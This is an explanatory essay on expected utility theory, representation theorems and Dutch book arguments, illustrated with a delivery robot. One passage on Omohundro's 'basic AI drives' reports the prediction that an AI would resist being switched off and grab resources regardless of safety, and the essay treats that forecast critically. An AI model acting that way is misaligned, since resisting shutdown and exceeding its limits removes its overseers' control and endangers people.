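# Counterfactual reasoning, von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences and Dutch book arguments as foundations for rational AI agents

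## What does it mean to call an agent rational in this sense?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. Its rule is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the theory mainly in the twentieth century, with human beings in mind. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it as their standard model of a rational agent, where an agent is anything that chooses between options. Three bodies of theory support the model. A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identifies the patterns of preference that fit the rule. Dutch book arguments link incoherent beliefs to sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Counterfactuals are claims about what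 would happen if something were so, and theories of counterfactuals connect an action to its results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents this as a minimal account of rationality, concerned with how an agent's attitudes fit together and not with whether its desires are good or its beliefs reasonable. A machine that wants to throw parcels into a canal could therefore count as rational if its attitudes fit together.

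### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town. The canal path always takes 40 minutes. Market Street takes 15 minutes when it is clear and an hour when market stalls block it, and the robot cannot see from the depot whether it will be clear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard names for the parts of a problem like this. The two routes are acts. The condition of the street is the state, a feature of the world outside the robot's control. The arrival times are outcomes, which matter to the robot for their own sake. In the simplest version of the theory, an act and a state together determine a single outcome.

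| Act | Market Street is clear | Market Street is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Take the canal path | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Take Market Street | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of its options. Given two options, the agent may strictly prefer one, be indifferent (rank them as equally good), or have no ranking of them at all. The standard theory assumes that the last case never occurs. Suppose the robot prefers 15 minutes to 40, and 40 to 60. These preferences don't yet settle which route to take, because Market Street offers a chance of both the best outcome and the worst. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, or sometimes a prospect.

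In a lottery in the strict sense, the probabilities are given, as they are in a fair draw, but the robot has to judge them for itself. Even if the town publishes figures on how often stalls block the street, the robot must judge whether those figures hold for today, just as the mountaineer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy must judge whether the weather statistics apply to the day of her climb. So the robot has to use its credence, which is its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose its credence that the street is clear is 0.7.

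A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent the agent's preferences. Give the 15-minute delivery a utility of 10, the 40-minute delivery 8 and the 60-minute delivery 0. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The canal path scores 8, since its outcome is certain. Market Street scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot should take the canal path, even though Market Street is quicker on average (28.5 minutes against 40). The customer might leave after 45 minutes, which would make a parcel arriving at 60 minutes useless. Utility can account for this loss of value, which is missing from an average of journey times.

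An agent's behaviour shows its credences. *The Next Swan* recounts a similar example from Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who worked out an early version of the theory in 1926, in which a traveller at a crossroads reveals his confidence in a route by how far he will go to check it. If the robot could see from a side street whether the stalls were up, it would take Market Street when the street was clear and the canal path when it was not, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. That is 1.4 more than it would get by taking the canal path without looking, so it should accept any detour that reduces its utility by less than 1.4. With a credence of 0.95 that the street was clear, it would have gone straight down Market Street for an expected utility of 9.5, and looking first would have added only 0.4.

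### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The numbers 10, 8 and 0 are partly arbitrary. If the robot only ever chose between sure outcomes, any three numbers in the right order would do. A utility function that records only the order of preference is called ordinal. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz, at 8, scratches talc, at 1, but that doesn't mean it is eight times as hard.

Comparing lotteries by expected utility requires the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities to be meaningful, as well as their order. Squaring the robot's utilities gives 100, 64 and 0, which rank the outcomes as before. But Market Street now has an expected utility of 70 and the canal path 64, so the recommendation changes to Market Street. A utility function that records the relative sizes of the gaps is called cardinal.

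Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the gaps. We offer the robot a choice between a certain 40-minute delivery and a lottery between 15 minutes and 60, and vary the chance of 15 minutes until the robot is indifferent. If that happens at 0.8, the 40-minute delivery lies four fifths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, which is why its utility was 8. The robot will also risk Market Street at any credence above 0.8. A robot with the squared utilities ranks the outcomes identically but is bolder, and would take the risk at any credence above 0.64.

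The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility and adding 5, a positive linear transformation, makes the outcomes worth 25, 21 and 5. Market Street then scores 19 and the canal path 21, so the recommendation stays the same. Without further assumptions, it therefore makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another, or to compare one robot's 8 with another robot's 8.

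The robot's utility of 8 summarises what it will gamble for, not an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. This doesn't settle whether the number also measures how much better one sure outcome is than another. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing this utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

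### The route not taken

With the original numbers, the robot takes the canal path, so its score of 7 for Market Street describes a journey that never happens. To rank the two routes, the robot has to estimate what would happen on the one it will reject. The formula expresses this estimate through P_A, the probability of an outcome supposing that the robot performs act A.

The estimate is easy to get wrong. If the robot's log shows a clear street on 95 of the last 100 mornings when it took Market Street, using 0.95 in the formula favors Market Street by 9.5 to 8. But if a human dispatcher chose the route on those mornings, and chose Market Street only after hearing that the stalls were down, the log is a poor guide to what would happen if the robot took the street today without such a report. The robot needs to estimate how often the street would be clear on mornings like this one, including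 those when it went by the canal and recorded nothing about the street.

Buchak's *Decision Theory* sets out a version of the formula that uses a counterfactual probability, the probability that a state would obtain "if I were to do A". This is the formula of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by the results they would bring about. Evidential decision theory instead ranks acts by how good the news would be that the agent had performed them. The two theories give the same answer for a robot whose choice of route carries no information about the stalls.

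Sometimes there may be no fact about what would have happened. If I turn down a bet on a coin and nobody tosses it, there is no particular side that would have landed up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Likewise, there may be no exact minute at which the robot would have reached the far end of Market Street, because pedestrians might or might not have stepped in front of it. Several philosophers, including David Lewis, deal with this by letting an act and a state together yield a range of outcomes, each with its own chance.

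### Description, norm and prediction

The statement that rational agents maximise expected utility can mean three different things. As a description, it means that some set of utilities and credences fits the agent's preferences. As a norm, it means that an agent's preferences ought to be such that some set fits them. As a prediction, it is about how a person or machine will behave. None of these claims follows from either of the others.

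The weakest sense is descriptive. Suppose a robot's entire program is an instruction to follow the canal path. It stores no utilities or credences, yet an observer can describe it with the numbers above, or equally well with a credence of 0.2 in a clear street and utilities of 10, 3 and 0. Observing more of an agent's preferences narrows the range of numbers that fit. A representation theorem shows that preferences meeting stated axioms fit some such set of numbers. Savage's version requires preferences over an enormous range of imaginable acts, and it leaves just one probability function and one utility scale.

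An agent's preferences can fit a set of probabilities and utilities without the agent actually having them. The same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Elliott (2026) contrasts two responses in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Constructivists take preferences as fundamental and treat probabilities as a device for representing patterns in them, while realists take a credence to be a psychological quantity that helps to cause the preferences. The difference can be concrete in a robot, since one machine may hold the figure 0.7 in memory and compute with it while another that behaves identically has only a one-line instruction.

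Describing an agent as an expected utility maximiser can also become empty. Suppose a robot picks the canal path over Market Street, Market Street over a hill road, and the hill road over the canal path. No utilities fit these choices, because the canal path would need both a higher and a lower utility than the hill road. An observer can rescue the description by declaring that "the canal path when the alternative was Market Street" and "the canal path when the alternative was the hill road" are different outcomes. Buchak discusses this move using the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. His reasons are intelligible: mountains frighten him, Rome bores him, and staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. Splitting his outcomes therefore seems fair. But if observers may split outcomes without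 limit, any behaviour would fit the description, and it would convey nothing about the agent. Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher James Dreier would distinguish them only where the agent actually has such a preference.

Buchak distinguishes two readings of the norm of maximising expected utility. On the narrow reading, an agent with a given utility function should maximise its expectation. On the wide reading, there should be some utility function whose expectation the agent maximises. An engineer who has written a utility function into a robot can apply the narrow reading and look for bugs. An observer who has only a record of the robot's preferences can apply only the wide reading, by asking whether those preferences are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms. The usual argument for the norm starts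 from a representation theorem and adds two premises that no theorem proves: that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and that an agent whose preferences can be represented by certain credences and utilities actually has them. Philosophers dispute both premises. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that representation theorems cannot serve as the foundation of either descriptive or normative decision theory.

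The theory predicts people's choices poorly in many situations. Psychologists and economists who want to forecast those choices have largely replaced it with alternatives such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), in which a person led to expect $2,000 treats anything less as a loss. These findings do not refute the theory as a norm, since people may simply be choosing badly. Likewise, even if the norm is sound, a machine may not follow it. Whether it does depends on how its makers built and trained it, and on what happens to it afterwards.

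### From Bernoulli to Omohundro

The idea of averaging utilities is older than any of the theorems. *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) begins its history with Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 proposed valuing a gamble by the expected utility of its winnings instead of the expected winnings. Under the older rule, a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on without end has infinite value, because each possible prize adds 50 cents to the expected winnings. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli explained this reluctance by arguing that an extra coin is worth less to a person the more money they already have.

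Bernoulli assumed one utility function for everybody. In 1926, Ramsey showed how to recover an agent's credences and values from its preferences. He and Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in 1937, gave the original arguments that incoherence exposes an agent to a sure loss. Ramsey at first read his theory as psychology. In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he instead treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency, which moved the theory from describing agents towards setting a norm for them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern traced their problems to the search for "an exact description" of how individuals pursue the greatest utility. The proof of their theorem followed in the 1947 edition. They took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage, in 1954, derived them from preferences, as Ramsey had sketched.

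The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the expected utility theorem to machines in papers of 2007 and 2008. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour. Its opening example is a chess-playing robot which, unless its makers take special care, will resist being switched off and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This is a prediction, and the theorem is only one of its premises. In a talk on the same material, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro presents the theorem as a result about how "any agent must behave", where "must" can express either a requirement or a forecast. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become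 an expected utility maximiser, and adds that, as Omohundro grants, real agents can be rational only approximately. Supporting the forecast also requires showing that something in a system's design, training or circumstances would bring its preferences into line with the axioms.

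## What does the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem prove?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity.

### The four axioms

Suppose the delivery robot breaks down at the depot and must hand its parcel to a courier firm. The parcel may arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost, and each firm publishes reliable probabilities for these three outcomes. Choosing a firm therefore means choosing a lottery in the strict sense, because the probabilities are known.

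Let L, M and N be lotteries. We write L ≽ M if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L to M, and L ∼ M if it is indifferent between them. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N with probability 1 − p.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good |
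| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N |
| Independence | For all L, M and N, and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them |

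Completeness and Transitivity together mean that the agent can rank all lotteries from best to worst, with ties. Even plausible preferences can fail this requirement. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) imagines someone who prefers $36 to $35 but has no preference between either sum and an even chance of $0 or $100. This person violates Transitivity if having no preference counts as indifference, and Completeness if it doesn't. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires Completeness.

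Independence is easiest to understand as a choice in two stages. The robot names a courier, and then a coin is tossed. On heads the parcel goes to the courier it named, and on tails it goes to courier N. If the robot prefers L to M, it should name L, because its choice makes no difference on tails. Fishburn shows how this reasoning can settle a comparison that is hard to make directly. Gamble R pays $50, $80 or $100 with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Gamble S pays $0, $80 or $100 with probabilities 0.02, 0.45 and 0.53. Both gambles can be split into the same two stages. With probability 0.9, each gives an even chance of $80 or $100. With probability 0.1, R pays $50 for sure, while S gives a 0.8 chance of $100 and otherwise pays nothing. So anyone who prefers a 0.8 chance of $100 to a sure $50 should prefer S to R. Many people nonetheless violate Independence in a pair of choices devised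 by the economist Maurice Allais.

The theorem needs Independence to hold in both directions. If an agent ranks L at least as high as M, it must rank their mixtures with N the same way, and if it ranks the mixtures that way, it must rank L at least as high as M. Suppose a robot ranks certain delivery today above everything else and is indifferent between all other lotteries, so that it considers a 99 per cent chance of delivery today no better than a 1 per cent chance. This robot satisfies the other three axioms and the first direction of Independence. But no utility function fits its preferences, because expected utility rises with the chance of the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only the first direction, which is too weak for the theorem.

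Continuity excludes outcomes so bad that no probability is small enough to make the risk worth taking. Fishburn compares a sure $1 with a gamble that pays $2 unless a penny lands heads on all n tosses, in which case the player is executed. Anyone who refuses this gamble for every n violates Continuity. At 100 tosses the chance of execution is below one in 10³⁰. A common defence of the axiom is that people who would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill already accept a tiny risk of death for a small reward. In 1954 Melvin Hausner studied agents whose preferences need not satisfy Continuity. In the simplest case where it fails, they compare lotteries by one expected utility and use a second only to break ties. A robot that put pedestrian safety absolutely before speed would have such preferences.

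The theorem also assumes that the agent ranks every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that are not actually available. Fishburn makes this assumption because it is mathematically convenient and lets utilities be measured easily with simple two-outcome lotteries. The theorem further assumes that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Fishburn concedes that people might find two stages more exciting than one. An agent that valued the suspense would violate this assumption, unless the description of each outcome included the suspense.

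### The theorem and its proof

Let the set of outcomes be finite. A preference relation over all the lotteries on those outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Here EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that L gives outcome xᵢ. If another function v also represents the preferences in this way, then v = au + c for some numbers a > 0 and c.

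It is easy to check that an agent whose preferences follow expected utility obeys the axioms. Any two numbers are comparable, and "at least as great as" is transitive, so Completeness and Transitivity hold. The expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities:

EU(pL + (1 − p)N) = pEU(L) + (1 − p)EU(N).

When the agent compares pL + (1 − p)N with pM + (1 − p)N, the term (1 − p)EU(N) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by p leaves a comparison of EU(L) with EU(M), as Independence requires. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N changes continuously from EU(N) to EU(L) and passes through every value between them, so Continuity holds.

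The other direction takes more work, because we have to construct utilities from preferences. Completeness and Transitivity let the robot rank the outcomes, so there is a best outcome, b (delivery today), and a worst, w (a lost parcel). If the robot were indifferent between b and w, it would be indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function would represent its preferences. Otherwise, let B(p) be the lottery that gives b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p.

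A higher chance of the best outcome is always better. For example, the robot prefers B(0.6) to B(0.4). It prefers b to w, and by Independence it still does when each is mixed with a 40 per cent chance of w. The first mixture is B(0.6), which is 60 per cent b and 40 per cent w, and the second is just w, so the robot prefers B(0.6) to w. B(0.4) is a mixture of two thirds B(0.6) and one third w, since two thirds of 0.6 is 0.4. Replacing the w with B(0.6) turns this mixture into B(0.6), and by Independence the replacement is an improvement, so B(0.6) ≻ B(0.4). The same argument works for any two probabilities.

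Delivery tomorrow lies between b and w, so by continuity the robot must be indifferent between it and some lottery B(p). Only one p works, because a higher chance of b would be better and a lower chance worse. If that p is 0.6, we define the utility of delivery tomorrow as 0.6. By the same definition, delivery today has a utility of 1 and a lost parcel 0.

Suppose courier L delivers today with probability 0.5, delivers tomorrow with probability 0.3 and loses the parcel with probability 0.2. By Independence, exchanging one part of a lottery for something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good, so we can replace the 0.3 chance of delivery tomorrow with a 0.3 chance of B(0.6). Only b and w remain as final outcomes, and the total probability of b is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. The robot is therefore indifferent between courier L and B(0.68). L's expected utility is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.3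 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68. With more outcomes, we make one substitution for each, and the result is always L ∼ B(EU(L)).

Courier M delivers today with probability 0.2, delivers tomorrow with probability 0.7 and loses the parcel with probability 0.1. By the same substitution, it is exactly as good as B(0.62). Since B(0.68) is better than B(0.62), Transitivity implies that the robot prefers courier L. Any two lotteries can be compared by their equivalent chances of the best outcome, which are their expected utilities. The averaging comes from the arithmetic of compound probabilities, because each utility is itself a probability of getting b, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the robot averages anything.

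An infinite set of outcomes may have no best or worst member. Fishburn's proof covers this case by taking any two lotteries, one better than the other, and scaling everything ranked between them from 0 to 1. It then shows that the scales for different pairs can be made to agree where they overlap. His version applies to all lotteries with finitely many possible results and allows unbounded utilities.

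### Uniqueness and rescaling

Suppose the expectation of another function, v, also represents the robot's preferences. The robot is indifferent between any outcome x and the lottery B(u(x)), so v must give them the same value:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]u(x) + v(w).

This has the form au(x) + c, where a = v(b) − v(w) is positive because b is better than w. Conversely, any function of this form preserves the ranking, because it multiplies every expected utility by the positive number a and adds c. Such a change of scale is called a positive linear transformation or, more precisely, a positive affine one. If v is 30 for delivery today and −20 for a lost parcel, it must be 50 × 0.6 − 20 = 10 for delivery tomorrow.

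| Function | Today | Tomorrow | Lost | Courier L | Courier M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| v = 50u − 20 | 30 | 10 | −20 | 14 | 11 |

The robot chooses courier L on both scales because the zero and the unit don't correspond to anything in its preferences. But the relative sizes of the differences are the same on both scales. The gap between tomorrow and today is two thirds of the gap between lost and tomorrow (0.4 / 0.6 on one scale and 20 / 30 on the other). This ratio reflects the robot's preferences, because it follows from the 0.6 chance of delivery today at which the robot was indifferent.

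### Outside the theorem

An agent can obey all four axioms without computing any utilities, as the robot with a one-line program does. Fishburn notes that any increasing transformation of expected utility puts the agent's lotteries in the same order. The cube of expected utility, for example, gives courier L about 0.31 and courier M about 0.24, but these numbers are not averages of the outcomes' cubed utilities. The theorem's uniqueness claim covers only functions that work by averaging, so it provides no evidence that the agent computes averages.

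The axioms don't restrict the agent's goals either. A robot that wanted parcels to get lost, with a utility of 0 for delivery today, 0.4 for delivery tomorrow and 1 for a lost parcel, would be just as coherent. Utility also doesn't have to measure self-interest. An agent that ranks outcomes only by how strangers fare can satisfy the axioms as well as one that cares only about its own profit.

If an agent violates an axiom, the theorem implies that no utility function represents its preferences by expected value. It doesn't imply that the agent will lose anything, because it involves no trades, prices or sequences of choices. Arguments that violators will lose need further premises about the trades that others offer them and how they respond. Even the link between preference and action is a separate assumption. Fishburn assumes that preferences govern decisions "to a greater or lesser extent".

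Finally, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. In one of Fishburn's examples, a builder has to submit a sealed bid for a job he expects to cost him $200,000. On a scale where a $10,000 loss has a utility of 0 and a $100,000 profit a utility of 1, a $10,000 profit has a utility of 0.5, because he is indifferent between it and an even chance of losing $10,000 or making $100,000. A $50,000 profit has a utility of 0.8, because he is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of making $100,000 and a 0.2 chance of losing $10,000. Work is scarce, so he regards going without the job as no better than doing it at a $10,000 loss. Combining his utilities with his chance of winning at each price, Fishburn recommends a bid of about $206,000. But the builder had to estimate those chances from experience, and the theorem gives no way to derive or check them.

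### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities and utilities together. His agent ranks acts, where an act is an assignment of an outcome to every possible state of the world. The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. To find P, Savage used bets. If the robot would rather stake a prize on the street being clear than on a train being late, it considers a clear street more probable. This method works only if the choice of prize makes no difference to which event the robot would bet on, so Savage made that an axiom.

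He also assumed that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive, that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, and that an outcome is equally good in whichever state it occurs. His Sure Thing Principle, the counterpart of Independence, requires the agent to compare two acts by ignoring the states in which they have the same outcome. Another axiom ensures that the states can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability, such as the possible sequences of results from more and more coin tosses. Savage showed that the preferences of an agent satisfying these axioms fit exactly one probability function. He then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain a utility function, unique up to a positive affine transformation.

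These probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's real beliefs and desires. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that the best explanation of the agent's preferences would be that it really has beliefs and desires with this structure.

Savage's agent has to rank many imaginable acts, including constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. The robot's canal path was a constant act, because it took 40 minutes whatever was happening on Market Street. But Savage's theorem also requires an act that takes 15 minutes whether or not stalls block the street, and no available route does that. Describing outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so to keep the value of each outcome independent of the state, we would have to replace "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather".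 The agent must then rank an act that produces lemonade in hot weather even when the weather is cold. In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts.

The theory also requires that states not depend on which act the agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and treats the length of her life as the state. Suppose her utilities are as follows.

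| Act | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Keep smoking | 10 | 2 |
| Quit | 9 | 1 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column, so it has the higher expected utility if we assign both acts the same probability of a long life. But quitting makes a long life more likely. If the probability of a long life is 0.5 for a smoker and 0.8 for someone who quits, smoking has an expected utility of 6 and quitting 7.4. To apply Savage's theory correctly, she would have to redescribe the states, perhaps by how her body is disposed to respond to smoking. This is circular, because to choose suitable states we must already know which ones she believes are independent of her acts, and the theorem was meant to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

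### Anscombe and Aumann's theorem

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified Savage's approach by combining known and unknown probabilities. In their theory, an act assigns each state a lottery instead of a single outcome. The lottery is like a roulette wheel, whose probabilities everyone knows, while the state is like the winner of a horse race, where the agent has to judge the probabilities for itself.

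We can use the wheel to measure the robot's credences. We offer the robot a choice between a prize if Market Street is clear and the same prize if the wheel stops on red, and adjust the share of red until the robot is indifferent. If the robot is indifferent when 70 per cent of the wheel is red, its credence that the street is clear is 0.7.

These acts can be mixed state by state, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to them directly. Anscombe and Aumann also assumed that the agent prefers some act to another, and added a monotonicity axiom, under which an act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state. Together, these assumptions give a unique probability function over the states and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation. The theorem works with a finite number of states, whereas Savage's requires infinitely many. However,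 the agent has to accept the wheel's probabilities at the outset. The theory also retains constant acts, states that don't depend on the act, and outcomes whose value doesn't depend on the state.

### Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's artificial acts by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire. His agent ranks propositions such as "it is raining" and "the robot takes the canal path". An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. To find how desirable a proposition A is, we divide it into the different ways it could be true, A₁, A₂ and so on, and weight the desirability of each by its probability given A:

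Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A).

The smoker's scores of 6 and 7.4 come from this formula, so she can describe her problem in terms of length of life after all. She also doesn't need constant acts, because she ranks only propositions that she considers possible. The formula is also that of evidential decision theory, because it weights results by their probability given that the agent performs the act. It requires the agent to have credences about its own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that such credences make sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that agents often need them to deliberate.

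Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. It requires a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of propositions that always divide into more specific ones. It also has two less familiar axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Under Averaging, if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" is neither better than both nor worse than both. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the agent ranks A and B equally and C higher, and no two of the three can be true together. If the agent also ranks "A or C" and "B or C" equally, then A and B must be equally probable, because if A were less probable than B, C would make up a larger share of "A or C" and make it better than "B or C". The axiom requires the test to give the same result whatever proposition replaces C. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

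Bolker's theorem determines less about the agent than Savage's. Unless the agent's preferences are unbounded, they can fit more than one probability function, and these functions may differ even on which of two propositions is more probable. The desirabilities are also not unique up to a positive affine transformation. This is a serious drawback for economists who think that preferences are the only evidence of belief. But Joyce thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to settle exactly what an agent believes. Where uniqueness matters, he adds axioms that apply directly to the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable.

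## What does a Dutch book show about an agent's beliefs?

Representation theorems derive an agent's credences from its preferences, whereas Dutch book arguments start from the credences and show which bets they would make acceptable. Suppose the delivery robot has a credence of 0.51 that Market Street is clear and 0.51 that it is not. If it values bets by its credences, it will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the street is clear, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. A bookie who sells it both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out $1, because exactly one ticket wins. The robot therefore loses 2 cents whether or not the street is clear. The figures come from Talbott (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

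Two tickets like these make up a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable given the agent's credences but together guarantee a loss. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the term in print to 1955, although Ramsey had already described the idea in 1926. Money pumps are similar but exploit an agent's preferences instead of its credences.

### De Finetti's theorem

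The robot's two credences obviously clash, since they add up to more than 1. With dozens of credences about related events, a clash can be much harder to see. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) identified exactly which sets of credences are open to a Dutch book.

Take a finite list of events E₁, …, Eₙ, and let pᵢ be the agent's credence in Eᵢ. A bet on Eᵢ with stake b costs bpᵢ and pays b if Eᵢ happens. A negative stake means that the agent sells the bet. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the credences extend to a probability measure. A probability measure assigns every event a number of at least 0, assigns 1 to any event that is certain to happen, and assigns "A or B" the sum of the numbers for A and B whenever the two cannot both happen. The agent doesn't need a credence in every event, as long as the missing ones could be filled in without breaking these rules.

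The proof is geometric. We write each way the events could turn out as a list of ones and zeros. For "clear" and "not clear" there are two possibilities, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The robot's credences are the point (0.51, 0.51). A probability measure assigns the possibilities weights that add up to 1, so coherent credences are always a weighted average of the possibilities. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. Here it is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the robot's point lies just off it.

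Let c be the agent's credences, S a list of stakes and w one of the possibilities. The agent's net gain in w is S · (w − c), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If c lies in the convex hull, it is a weighted average of the possibilities. Averaging the agent's gains with the same weights gives S · (c − c) = 0, so the gains cannot all be negative and no Dutch book exists.

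If c lies outside the hull, let c* be the nearest point inside it, and set the stakes to S = c − c*. Every possibility w then satisfies S · (w − c*) ≤ 0, because otherwise a short step from c* towards w would bring us closer to c. It follows that

S · (w − c) = S · (w − c*) − S · (c − c*) ≤ −|c − c*|².

The agent therefore loses at least the squared distance between c and c*, whatever happens. For the robot, c* is (0.5, 0.5), so each stake is 0.01 and the loss is 0.0002. Multiplying the stakes by 100 gives the two $1 tickets and the loss of 2 cents.

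*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out this proof and uses similar geometry for other rules about belief. The key step is to find a flat surface with the credences on one side and every possibility on the other. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) explains that de Finetti later weakened his standard slightly, requiring only that agents be able to get as close as they like to breaking even, rather than that they avoid every sure loss.

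Both directions of the theorem matter to the argument because, as Hájek observes, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to become coherent if coherent agents faced it too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that coherent agents are safe from finite books of this kind.

### The largest guaranteed profit

A credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation is a smaller mistake than a credence of 0.9 in both. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, measures the size of such mistakes by the most that a bookie could be sure of winning. Divide the ways the world could be into atoms, the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event Eᵢ happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The bookie chooses stakes b₁, …, bₙ to

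maximise minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bookie's profit in atom j, and the minimum is the bookie's lowest profit across all atoms. Without the limit on total stakes, the bookie could double any sure profit by doubling the bets. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The answer is 0 exactly when the credences are coherent.

Suppose the robot distinguishes three conditions of the street: clear, half blocked and fully blocked. It has a credence of 0.40 in "clear", 0.35 in "half blocked" and 0.81 in "clear or half blocked". The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.06. The bookie buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events from the robot and sells it a third of a ticket on "clear or half blocked". The payouts cancel whichever condition holds, and the bookie keeps 0.81/3 − 0.40/3 − 0.35/3 = 0.02.

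The same number measures how far the credences are from being coherent. If the robot raised its first two credences by 0.02 and lowered the third by 0.02, it would have 0.42, 0.37 and 0.79, which are coherent. No smaller adjustment would do, if we measure an adjustment by the largest change to any single credence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that the two quantities are always equal. In symbols, the largest guaranteed profit is

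min over π of maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|,

where π is a probability distribution over the atoms and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it gives to Eᵢ.

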